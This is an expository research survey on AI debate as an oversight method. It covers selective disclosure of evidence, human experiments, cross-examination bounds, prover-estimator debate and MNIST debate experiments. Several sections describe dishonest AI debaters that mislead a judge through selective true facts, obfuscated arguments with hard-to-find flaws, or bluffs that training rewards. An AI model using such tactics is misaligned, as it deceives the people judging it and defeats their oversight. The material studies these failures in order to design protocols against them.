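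Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, adapted a model from Milgrom's 1981 paper to measure this effect. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability. A sender sees its color, draws N balls marked A, B, C or D, and may show up to K of them to a receiver, who guesses the color. Red urns contain 45 percent As and 10 percent Ds, and yellow urns contain 10 percent As and 45 percent Ds. The sender always wants the receiver to guess red.

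In the equilibrium they study, the sender shows the K best balls, and the receiver assumes that the hidden balls are no better than the worst one shown. The table gives the probability of a red urn when a fully skeptical receiver sees only As.

| Balls the sender could choose from | One A, with a limit of one | Three As, with a limit of three |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the limit | 82% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 93% |
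| 50 | 50% | 53% |

A selection-naive receiver would believe 82 or 99 percent in every row. A skeptical receiver avoids that mistake but learns almost nothing when the sender has fifty balls to choose from, because almost any sender can then find three As. Skepticism therefore keeps the judge from being misled, but it doesn't supply the missing facts.

More choice isn't always worse, however. When the sender can show at most three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess rises from 0.69 to 0.84 if the sender has ten balls instead of three, then falls to 0.22 with fifty. Ten balls from a red urn include three As 90 percent of the time, and ten from a yellow urn only 7 percent of the time, so a sender who doesn't show three As probably has a yellow urn. This benefit disappears once senders with either urn usually have three As to show.

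This model has only one sender, but adding an opponent doesn't solve the problem when both sides have plenty to show. In the survey with 66 yes answers and 33 no answers, each debater has shown ten answers supporting its side after ten rounds. Each could have done so whichever side was right, so the skeptical judge is at 50 percent, just like the naive one.

A judge can do better by announcing in advance that some facts will count for more. Glazer and Rubinstein summarize a 1990 result by Fishman and Hagerty about one speaker who can show one of several equally informative signals. The best rule puts the signals in a fixed order and takes a later signal to mean that all the earlier ones are unfavorable. Suppose there are five signals, each right 70 percent of the time. If the speaker can pick any favorable one, the judge gives the false answer an average probability of 46 percent. With the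 fixed order, this falls to 38 percent. Heckett and Conitzer's rule that favors countries with seven-letter names uses the same idea with two speakers.

### Why the same reply can win or lose

In Glazer and Rubinstein's problem, each of five facts favors one of two debaters, and the judge wants to pick the side that most of them favor after hearing only two. If each debater shows one fact and the judge is selection-naive, the two facts cancel out whenever both sides have something to show, which is true in 30 of the 32 combinations. A judge who then tosses a coin is wrong in 15 of them on average. The best rules avoid most of these mistakes, leaving five when both debaters speak at once, four when only one speaks, and three when one speaks and the other replies.

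The rule that makes only three mistakes is strangely specific. Alice names a fact that favors her, and Bob wins only if he can give one of the replies in this table.

| Alice's opening | Replies that win for Bob |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Alice wins undeservedly if she has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4. She loses undeservedly if she has only facts 1, 3 and 5. The judge is right in the other 29 combinations.

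Under this rule, fact 3 is a winning reply to fact 2 but a losing reply to fact 1. Alice wins if she opens with 1 and Bob replies with 3, and she also wins if she opens with 3 and Bob replies with 1. A judge who weighed the two facts against each other would reach the same verdict in either order. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for this problem has this inconsistency.

The reason is that Alice's opening makes Bob reveal whether he has fact 2. Under the rule, he answers fact 1 with fact 2 if he has it. If he replies with fact 3 instead, the judge learns that fact 3 is his and fact 2 is Alice's. Alice then has facts 1 and 2 and needs only one of the remaining two, so she has the majority with probability 3/4. If Bob does reply with fact 2, the judge also learns that Alice had no opening that Bob couldn't answer, because she would have used it. That leaves only five combinations,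 and she has the majority in just one of them, so her chance is 1/5.

The judge must announce the rule because the same procedure has other equilibria. In one, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, both debaters go through the facts in numerical order and the judge draws conclusions from the ones they skip. This equilibrium leads to seven mistakes. If the judge interprets silence differently than a debater expects, the debater may lose a case they should have won.

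The rule also needlessly limits debaters to showing facts that help them. A feature debate has no such restriction, and without it two arguments are enough for the judge to always be right. Imagine the five facts placed around a circle. If Alice opens by claiming a fact, Bob has to show that one of the next two is his to win. If she opens by conceding a fact to Bob, he has to show that the one before it or one of the two after it is also his. Suppose she has facts 1, 2 and 4. She concedes fact 5, Bob can't show that 4, 1 or 2 is his, and she wins. With three or more facts she always has a winning opening, and with fewer Bob always has an answer. So the naive judge's fifteen expected mistakes come from how the judge interprets the facts, since the same number of true facts can support a verdict that is always right.

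### Do people correct for selection?

Some people seem to sense that a debater's choice of reply can reveal unfavorable evidence the debater left out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it declined in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students thought Manila was the most persuasive, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 percent of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels. Geography has no bearing on the question, but a debater who answers Bangkok with Cairo can make listeners suspect that education declined in Manila too.

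In a third question about television schedules, 69 percent of 58 students preferred to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than Thursday. These small surveys measure which replies people find convincing, not whether those preferences help judges decide better. Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the best reply rule stated in everyday terms makes seven mistakes. Under that rule, a debater answers a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. Their one-speaker rule makes four mistakes, using only the same two groups of cities.

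Experiments with money at stake suggest that people correct for selection, but not enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. They disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the unraveling that the theory predicts was incomplete.

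Farina and colleagues tested the urn game with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The students played thirty rounds, and the analysis used the last fifteen. They knew both K and N, and after each round they saw the color of the urn and all the balls the sender had drawn. Few real judges learn that much about what they weren't shown.

Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more to choose from. Their average guess after a single A was 82 percent when the sender had one ball and 64 percent when the sender had fifty. But for messages of equal quality, they lowered their guesses by only about two-thirds as much as the senders' actual behavior called for, or about four-fifths as much in the treatment with ten balls and three slots. The average guess was too high in all six treatments, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

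Farina and colleagues explain these errors with a model in which a fixed proportion of receivers takes whatever they see at face value and the rest reason correctly. Both the selection-naive judge and the fully skeptical judge therefore exaggerate how people behave. Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave senders two attributes to disclose instead of one. The senders revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be more suspicious, especially of those who disclosed only one attribute, but the receivers did not become more suspicious.

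The senders in the urn game were also more honest than the theory predicts. A minority (17 percent in the treatment with fifty balls and three slots) showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, at a considerable cost to themselves. The displayed balls therefore carried more information than expected. The correlation between the urn's color and an ideal receiver's guess was 0.39 instead of the predicted 0.22, but for the real receivers' guesses it was only 0.15. An AI debater trained only to win has no comparable reason to hold back, so results from human senders probably understate the harm of selection in a debate between AI systems.

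When the senders had many balls to choose from, they filled at least 95 percent of their slots, so requiring them to fill every slot would have changed little. Similarly, a ban on stalling helps when one side has run out of facts, as Alice does in the painting example, but not when both sides have plenty.

### When a naive jury still gets it right

If judges can't be relied on to correct for selection, the rules of the debate might correct for it. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) describes such a case in an idealized model of a civil trial. The litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show the jury only part of it. The jury has a biased prior and treats what it sees as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

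A simplified example shows how costs can have this effect. One-fifth of a company's products are defective, and the damages will be $100,000 times the proportion of defective products among those the jury sees. Either side can test products at $100 each. The plaintiff shows only the defective ones and the company only the sound ones. On average, finding a defective product takes five tests and costs $500, and finding a sound one costs $125.

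Each side goes on testing until another exhibit would gain it less than it costs. An extra defective item raises the proportion by S/M², where S is the number of sound items on display and M is the total. An extra sound item lowers it by D/M², where D is the number of defective ones. The two stopping points are therefore

100,000 × S/M² = 500

100,000 × D/M² = 125

Dividing one by the other gives S = 4D, so one in five of the items the jury sees is defective. Each side tests 160 products. The plaintiff finds 32 defective ones and the company finds 128 sound ones, so the jury's naive average is 20 percent, which is correct.

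A biased jury reaches the same result if the bias is small enough. If the jurors start out as though they had already seen 20 defective products, the plaintiff needs to show only 12, and the total is still 32 out of 160. But if they start out as though they had seen 100, the plaintiff has no reason to pay for any tests. Only the company pays for them, and the jury's final estimate is 35 percent instead of 20. So the result holds only if both sides produce evidence and a test costs them the same amount. If a test cost the plaintiff twice as much as it cost the company, the jury's final estimate would be 11 percent.

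The mechanism depends on how hard it is to get rare evidence. Defective products are hard to find, so the plaintiff shows fewer of them. In a feature debate, a debater can reveal a rare fact as easily as a common one, and the number of arguments is fixed, so the displayed proportions need not match the real ones.

### Tying space to items

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gets a similar result without any costs by controlling how much exposure each piece of evidence can get. Two advocates want to push a decision in opposite directions, and each controls its own pool of true observations. The judge averages the observations on display and ignores the fact that the advocates chose which ones to show. Before anyone sees the evidence, an institution divides the available exposure between the two sides and assigns a fixed part of it to each item. If an advocate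 withholds an item, its share of the exposure is lost.

In their example, both pools come from the same population, in which an observation is 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5. The correct answer is the mean, which is 5. If the advocates have equal space and can choose what to show, one shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and the average is 6.5. The average would be the same if only one observation in a hundred were a 9 and the correct answer were 4.05, so the judge can't learn from the record how common each value is.

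Now suppose the space belongs to the items, with 100 items and equal total exposure on each side. The upward advocate has about twenty 9s and shows them, and the space for its eighty 4s stays empty. The downward advocate shows about eighty 4s. The judge averages twenty 9s and eighty 4s and gets 5. In general, the decision c ends up where the upward and downward pressures are equal:

½ × 1/5 × (9 − c) = ½ × 4/5 × (c − 4)

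which gives c = 5. Each advocate shows exactly the items on its own side of c, since adding an item above the current average raises it and adding one below lowers it. Cao and Sun prove that for any finite pools, if each advocate knows what the other holds, every equilibrium leads to the same decision.

Equal exposure works here for any population, even a lopsided one, because the total shortfall of the values below a mean always equals the total excess of those above it. The exposure must be equal, since giving the upward advocate two-thirds of it would change the answer to 5.67. The two pools must also come from populations with the same distribution. In another of their examples, the truth is either 4 or 6, and the side arguing against the truth has the more widely scattered estimates. Equal exposure then gives 4.3 and 5.7. The upward side would need 31 percent of the exposure to get 4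 and 69 percent to get 6, so no share fixed in advance is right in both cases.

Even with the correct average, the judge loses some precision. When observations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the truth is the midpoint, selection raises the variance of the decision by 25 percent compared with full disclosure. These results are for large pools, so the judge has to read a long record or rely on someone else to calculate the average.

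### Would this help in a feature debate?

Cao and Sun's judge averages evidence, whereas a judge with independent evidence adds up its strength in log-odds. When the judge averages, ten 9s and ten 4s have the same effect as one 9 and one 4, and an advocate who adds a 7 to a set of 9s weakens the case. When the judge adds, every favorable fact helps, however weak, and ten facts of equal strength count ten times as much as one. The adding judge goes wrong only when there isn't room to show every fact, but an averaging judge can be wrong even after seeing a very long record, if the record shows facts in the wrong proportions.

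Assigning each slot to an item in advance can nevertheless help an adding judge when time is short. In the survey, ten rounds of free choice leave the judge at 50 percent. Suppose instead that someone picks twenty respondents at random beforehand and assigns ten to each debater, who may reveal each answer or leave the slot blank. On average, Alice will have about 6.7 yes answers to show and Bob about 3.3 no answers. The difference adds 2.3 to the log-odds, which puts the judge at about 91 percent for the answer that is in fact practically certain. Hearing all twenty answers would give 99 percent, so the debaters' selection still lowers the judge's confidence.

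For the painting, if each side had ten randomly assigned slots drawn from the 43 relevant facts, the judge would end at log-odds of about −1.2 on average, a probability of 24 percent. When the debaters choose freely, the judge ends at 73 percent after the same ten rounds. The true answer is 0.7 percent. Cao and Sun's theorems don't cover these cases, because the judge adds up the evidence and the samples are small, but the same mechanism applies, since a side with many facts gets to use more of its slots.

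Random slots require somebody to list the relevant facts in advance. Most features of a world are irrelevant to any given question, so slots drawn from the whole list would nearly all be useless. Random slots also prevent debaters from searching. If one of the ten bridge inspections had failed, an opponent assigned three at random would miss the failure 70 percent of the time, whereas one who could choose freely would show it in the first argument. Tying slots to items works well for questions about proportions, such as how many people said yes, but free choice is better when a single fact can settle the question.

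## What changes when debaters can challenge each other's claims?

In every debate so far, each argument has revealed one fact, so Bob couldn't claim that all forty X-ray patches of the painting were clean and leave it to Alice to find an exception. Real debaters often make sweeping claims like this, and their opponents attack the weakest one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the judge in a feature debate learns only from the facts that the debaters reveal, so twenty arguments convey twenty facts. In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, by contrast, a short exchange can settle a question that depends on an exponentially large tree of arguments and counterarguments. Shah attributed the difference to feature debate's rules, which don't let debaters break the question into smaller ones or challenge an opponent's answer to one of them.

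These moves remove most of the failures described earlier. When all ten bridge inspections passed and Bob answers "not all of them", Alice can ask him which one failed. The judge then looks up the inspection he names, and Bob loses. Asking for a specific inspection may be too much, since that is harder to answer than the original yes-or-no question. In that case, Alice can ask which half of the list contains the failure and keep halving, which reaches a single inspection in at most four steps. The same halving works for the committee, because debaters who disagree about whether the total is odd must also disagree about whether the total for one half of the members is odd. In the drug trial, the honest debater can ask which problem makes the data invalid, and then has to rebut only that one.

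Shah was less worried about questions that don't divide neatly into parts. If the judge starts and ends at 1/2, the debate hasn't helped but hasn't misled anyone.

Kovařík agreed that these failures disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He and Carey had meant them as simple illustrations of general problems, and he expected those problems to return in other forms. Under any rules, there is a limit to how long an explanation a debater can get across to a given judge, and a true claim that needs a longer one will lose. Debaters then need a way to convince the judge that a question is too hard to explain, without this becoming an excuse that works every time.

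### How can one line of argument stand for a whole tree?

Suppose a debate lasts twenty turns, with two possible replies at each turn. It could then go about a million ways, and the judge hears only one of them. Irving and colleagues argue that hearing one can be enough, because each debater has already considered the alternatives. If Bob picks the reply he thinks most damaging to Alice's case and she can answer it, the judge has reason to think she could have answered the others. This depends on Bob's skill, because answering a weak reply doesn't show that Alice could have answered a stronger one he missed.

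Debate also depends on a strict rule that a debater who changes their answer loses. If Alice gives up Alaska in the holiday debate and switches to Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob has beaten the answer she gave. Without this rule, the debate would branch out again and the judge would have to compare every destination.

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with the categories that computer scientists use to rank problems by difficulty. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Without debaters, the judge can answer only questions that a fast program can answer. A judge who hears one debater can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an opponent may reply, the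 judge can handle questions of the form "Is there a proposal to which nobody has a good objection?", and each further turn adds another layer. When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the category of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Their example is counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and Alice claims there are 82,026. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those two counts is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. She splits that half in the same way, and after twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and then test whether that number is prime.

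Shah estimated that, with a fast judge, a feature debate can settle only questions that a fast program could answer. But debaters with unlimited computing power don't exist, and Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only". In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

### One wrong step out of a thousand

Cross-examination lets debaters get to the disputed point in one move. One debater writes out every intermediate result, the other points to a single wrong step, and the judge checks that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives an exact count of how much the judge has to read.

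Suppose a bridge passed all four of its inspections, but Alice falsely claims that it failed at least one. The calculation has three steps, and she has to give a result for each.

| Step | Correct result | What Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did inspections 1 and 2 both pass? | yes | yes |
| 2. Did inspections 3 and 4 both pass? | yes | no |
| 3. Are the results of steps 1 and 2 both "yes"? | yes | no |

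Bob points to step 2. The judge looks up inspections 3 and 4, sees that both passed, and rules against Alice. She could have put the false result in step 3 instead, but then Bob would have pointed there. She can't avoid a false step, because correct steps applied to true facts end in "yes". If an inspection had failed, Alice could have filled in every step correctly, and Bob would have had no false step to point to.

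With 1,024 inspections there are 1,023 steps. Bob needs ten bits, or yes/no digits, to identify the wrong step. The judge reads those ten bits, the step's two inputs and Alice's result, 13 bits in total. A feature debate on the same question needs 1,024 rounds to guarantee the right answer.

The theorem says that the judge never needs more than

log₂(circuit size) + 3

bits. A circuit is a calculation broken into simple steps, each of which combines two yes/no inputs into one yes/no result, and its size is the number of steps. The limit grows very slowly, so a calculation with a billion steps needs only 33 bits. The drug trial becomes easy too. Suppose there are 100 possible problems, each with its own possible fix, and the data are valid if the staff followed the protocol and every problem that occurred was fixed. This takes about 300 steps, so the judge reads 12 bits, however many problems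 the dishonest debater would have liked to raise.

This makes the debate longer, because Alice has to write down 1,023 results, most of which the judge will never read. For very small questions, it doesn't save the judge any reading either. With four inspections, the judge reads five bits, one more than the number of inspections.

In a second method, closer to Shah's halving, the debaters take turns choosing which branch of the calculation to follow until they reach a single fact. The judge reads one bit per level, plus the fact itself, so 1,024 inspections take 11 bits instead of the 13 needed with cross-examination. But the second method does badly on calculations with many levels. If a calculation has a million steps arranged in 1,024 levels, the judge reads 1,025 bits, compared with 23 with cross-examination.

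Debaters can even dispute the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out step by step how the judge would reach a verdict, Bob points to an error, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses this method to extend the result to every question in PSPACE, so the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

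### What the 13 bits assume

The judge and the debaters have to agree beforehand on how the answer follows from the facts. This is easy for the bridge, because the rule that all inspections must pass is part of the question. It is also easy for the survey with 66 yes answers and 33 no answers. A debater can write down the running count after each respondent, and the opponent can point to any entry where the count is wrong, so the debate no longer goes 33 rounds without progress.

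The painting example is harder. If the judge accepts that the canvas has a strength of 1.0 and each clean patch 0.2, a debater can write out the running total over all 43 facts in the same way. But if Alice says a clean patch has a strength of 0.05, she and Bob disagree about the rules of the calculation, and the judge can't settle that by checking a single step.

The debaters also have to be ideal. Both must know every fact, and Bob must be able to find Alice's false step wherever she puts it. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how much the judge has to read when the debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

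Finally, the judge must not make mistakes, because when a verdict rests on 13 bits, misreading one can reverse it. Even a correct verdict settles only the question asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can still choose which true claims to present, and so influence what the judge learns about other matters.

### When the judge's answers are uncertain

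Most steps that need human judgment are less clear-cut than checking whether an inspection passed. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system collects the studies, discards those with clear flaws, and combines the results. Raters will disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the debater doing this work must predict what share of them would see one in each study. If it predicts three-quarters, the opponent can dispute this, and the judge then asks raters. The first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

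In the formal version, the calculation has T steps. At each step, the first debater states the probability of a "yes", and that probability and a random number determine the result. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control it. The opponent may stop the debate at any step and have the judge test the stated probability.

Small errors can add up in such a debate. Suppose all 1,024 inspections certainly passed, but the first debater claims a 0.999 chance for each. Multiplying these gives about a 36 percent chance that all of them passed, although the true answer is 100 percent. The opponent can challenge any step, but each is off by only 0.001, and the judge would have to ask thousands of raters to notice the error.

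Limiting how much the judgments can affect the answer solves this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a calculation K-Lipschitz if changing every judgment's probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. If K is 1, an error of 0.001 in every judgment changes that probability by less than 0.001. For the 1,024 inspections, K is about 1,024, so the same error can make the answer useless.

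The judge has to measure a disputed probability to within a margin proportional to 1/K. Halving the margin of an average takes four times as many samples, so the number of human judgments grows with K². The judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. K can be as large as T, and it nearly is for the inspections. Their K² is about a million, so the judge would do less work by looking at all 1,024.

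The constants are also large. With those in the published protocol, the judge draws about 20 million samples to settle a single dispute when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with different constants. The theorem is best read as a statement about scaling. If K stays the same, a longer calculation doesn't require more human judgments.

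A debater with the right answer wins at least 60 percent of the time if careful human judgment of the whole calculation would be right more than two-thirds of the time. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict brings that rate as close to 100 percent as needed. But sampling more human judgments doesn't help if the raters all make the same mistake, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when the judge is reliably wrong on some questions.

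### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination doesn't help if the honest debater can't find the false step. A dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is very hard to locate, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites this problem as one of the recent concerns about debate, and proposes protocols with a single AI system and no opponent.

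*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from the AI researcher Beth Barnes, in which Alice and Bob debate whether the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on that difficulty. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, so he doesn't know what to write in the few bits that the judge can still read.

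Suppose Alice splits her claim in two, then keeps splitting the disputed part, for ten splits in all. If her opponent guesses which part is false each time, he will reach the false statement in only one of 1,024 debates on average. In the other 1,023, her false claim goes undetected and training rewards her for it. Barnes reported in 2020 that obfuscated arguments had also come up naturally in experiments, without anyone designing a trick around prime numbers.

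The 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments avoids the problem by making the first debater write out the complete argument in steps that a human could check. An honest opponent can then go through every step in a reasonable time. But the protocol loses much of the tree's appeal, because Alice can no longer leave most of the argument unstated.

### Letting Bob say "probably"

Prover-estimator debate keeps the tree but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. It works like this:

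1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a statement that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error when she correctly says whether his probability for a claim is too high or too low. At the intermediate levels, the protocol measures this error by comparing Bob's earlier probability with the one implied by his new estimates. At the bottom level, a person's judgment replaces the new estimates. The available reward grows from level to level, so an honest Alice who loses points early can more than make up for them later.

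In the prime example, suppose Alice gives ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. Bob reasons that exactly one contains the smaller factor and that each is equally likely to, so he gives each statement a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten and bluffs again, he will be off by about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she has. The ratio he needs between his computing power and hers grows roughly as 2 to the power of three times the number of subclaims, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

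The same tactic works against an honest Alice. Suppose all 1,024 inspections passed, and she offers each result as a subclaim. Bob says that one inspection failed but he doesn't know which, and gives each subclaim a probability of 1,023/1,024. Alice can show that any one of these probabilities is too low, but only by about 0.001, so she earns almost nothing for a correct argument. The judge can't distinguish her honest claim about the bridge from her bluff about the prime.

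Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are coordinated. For the 1,024 inspections, ρ is 1,024, because a single failure in a random place makes each subclaim wrong with probability 1/1,024 and the conclusion wrong every time.

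This definition has been corrected. An earlier version of the paper limited the effect of changes in conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The current version dates from July 2026.

Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds do. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the favorable studies (a sixth of all the studies), so ρ is 4. The random check of papers that Li and colleagues propose relies on the same margin.

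Splitting the bridge question into halves doesn't help. Each step then depends only on whether both halves passed, and ρ is just 2. But an honest Alice's guaranteed reward for an argument with d levels is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/2,048 for ten levels of halving. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a clear signal, which is no better than letting Bob guess.

If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose with a correct answer, but a dishonest Alice can't gain on average from an incorrect one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. Someone who used the protocol to approve bridges would reject some sound ones, whereas the feature debate can lead to confidently rejecting sound bridges or approving unsound ones.

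The guarantee covers average accuracy over many questions, which is weaker than Kovařík and Carey's worst-case standard. It also requires that nearly all the questions meet two conditions. If each argument has three levels and ρ is 4, the theorem guarantees 95 percent accuracy only if at most about one question in 25,600 involves unstable arguments and at most about one in 25,600 includes a subclaim of Alice's that she can't answer.

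### How the conditions compare

K-Lipschitz calculations and ρ-stable arguments, like the known importance weights in the surveyor's score, limit how much the answer can change because of things the judge hasn't checked.

Capping how much each fact can change the answer also limits K and ρ. Suppose the caps add up to C. If every probability is off by at most δ, the answer is off by at most C × δ, so K needs to be no larger than about C. For a yes/no question, the conclusion can be wrong only if the caps on the wrong facts add up to at least 1. If each fact is wrong with probability at most ε, those caps add up to at most C × ε on average, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most C × ε, and ρ is also no larger than C.

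The reverse isn't true, because a feature debate also needs the caps to shrink quickly. With challenges, a debater can direct the judge to any fact, and only the total of the caps matters. For an average of a million equally important yes/no facts, a feature debate needs 900,000 rounds to guarantee an error below 10 percent. In the protocol for uncertain judgments, K is 1.

K and ρ also depend on the facts, whereas an importance weight must be the same in every possible world. The table shows the difference for three yes/no questions whose facts are certain.

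| Question and facts | Total of the caps, C | K | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did all 1,024 inspections pass? All did | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Do most of 99 papers support the claim? 50 do | 99 | 50 | 50 |
| Do most of 99 papers support the claim? 66 do | 99 | about 2.8 | about 3.9 |

Each of the 99 papers has a cap of 1 because it could decide the majority in some possible world. But when 66 papers support the claim, 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the majority. In that case, K is slightly smaller than ρ because K accounts only for independent errors, while Bob can coordinate his.

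A wide margin helps with the papers but not with the bridge, because every inspection has to pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating questions like the bridge separately. Debaters could submit mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. The researchers don't know whether all important questions fall into one of these groups, or whether some other protocol could work without stability.

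## What have experiments shown about judges who see only part of the evidence?

The theorems assume debaters who never make mistakes and, in most cases, a judge who handles probability perfectly. Experiments replace one or both with, for example, an image classifier, a language model or a paid participant, and measure how often the judge is right. The experiment closest to a feature debate is the 2018 game about handwritten digits, which gave Kovařík and Carey the idea of a world made of pixels.

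### Four or six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit a picture showed, using pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both programs saw the whole picture. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had four or six. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only those pixels, and the debater whose digit it rated higher won.

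The researchers trained the classifier on randomly picked pixels before the debates and then left it unchanged. It therefore treated every pixel as randomly picked, as the selection-naive judge does. The debaters could test moves on the classifier and searched 10,000 continuations before each move, so they probably played close to optimally.

| Pixels | Rounds | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar commits to one digit | Honest debater wins, liar doesn't commit |
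|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest debater still had to beat the best of the nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to commit, the judge could name any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge named a wrong one. The liar could also switch lies to suit the pixels already shown. Debaters in a feature debate choose their answers before they argue, so the version with commitment is the closer match.

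The honest debater did better when it moved second, by about 3 percentage points with commitment and by 14 to 17 points without it. Feature debate predicts this last-mover advantage.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easily mistaken for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A feature debate would allow that argument.

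The experiment shows that skilled debaters with opposed interests can help a judge who sees only a few true facts and ignores how they were selected. It provides little evidence about the error bounds. Nobody measured how much a single pixel can change the answer, and the pixels of one pen stroke are hardly independent once the digit is fixed, so neither favorable case clearly applies. The percentages are also averages over many pictures, and on about one picture in nine, some lie won even with six pixels.

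### One adviser instead of two debaters

Anyone who can see the picture will pick more useful pixels than random selection would, so a comparison with random pixels can't show whether the opponent mattered. To test that, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and nobody replies.

The online post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* adds this comparison to the digit game. The experimenters cut each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four. In consultancy, one program names a class and picks all four cells. In debate, the first program names a class, an opponent tries to lower the judge's confidence in it, and the two take turns picking the cells. All the programs play perfectly against the judge, which is again a small classifier trained on random cells.

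The pictures came from three collections, each in an original and an altered version. The alteration removes the simple differences between classes, so the crudest classifiers do no better than chance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the six sets. For consultancy and debate, this is how often the first program chose to defend the true class.

| Pictures | Judge with four random cells | Consultancy | Debate, two rounds | Judge's average over all sets of four cells | Classifier that sees everything |
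|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 | 99.2 |
| Digits, altered | 58.0 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 99.7 |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 97.0 |
| Color photographs | 39.3 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 | 70.9 |

A perfect adviser does badly because it finds the rare cells that make the judge confident of something false. Across the six sets, its answers were 3 to 23 points less accurate than those of an adviser that showed random cells. Adding an opponent mostly prevents this. The first debater's answers ranged from 4 points less accurate to 2 points more accurate than those of the adviser that showed random cells. *my personal research agenda version 1* gives similar figures for a digit experiment, about 95 percent for debate and 90 percent for consultancy.

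Debate was hardly more accurate than a method with no arguing, which averaged the judge's opinion over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. No choice of skill level put debate ahead by more than 3 points. Random sampling did well in the survey example too. However, the averaging requires the judge to see the whole picture, which defeats the purpose when the judge's time is short. Random evidence is also unusually informative in these pictures. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would rarely help answer a particular question about it.

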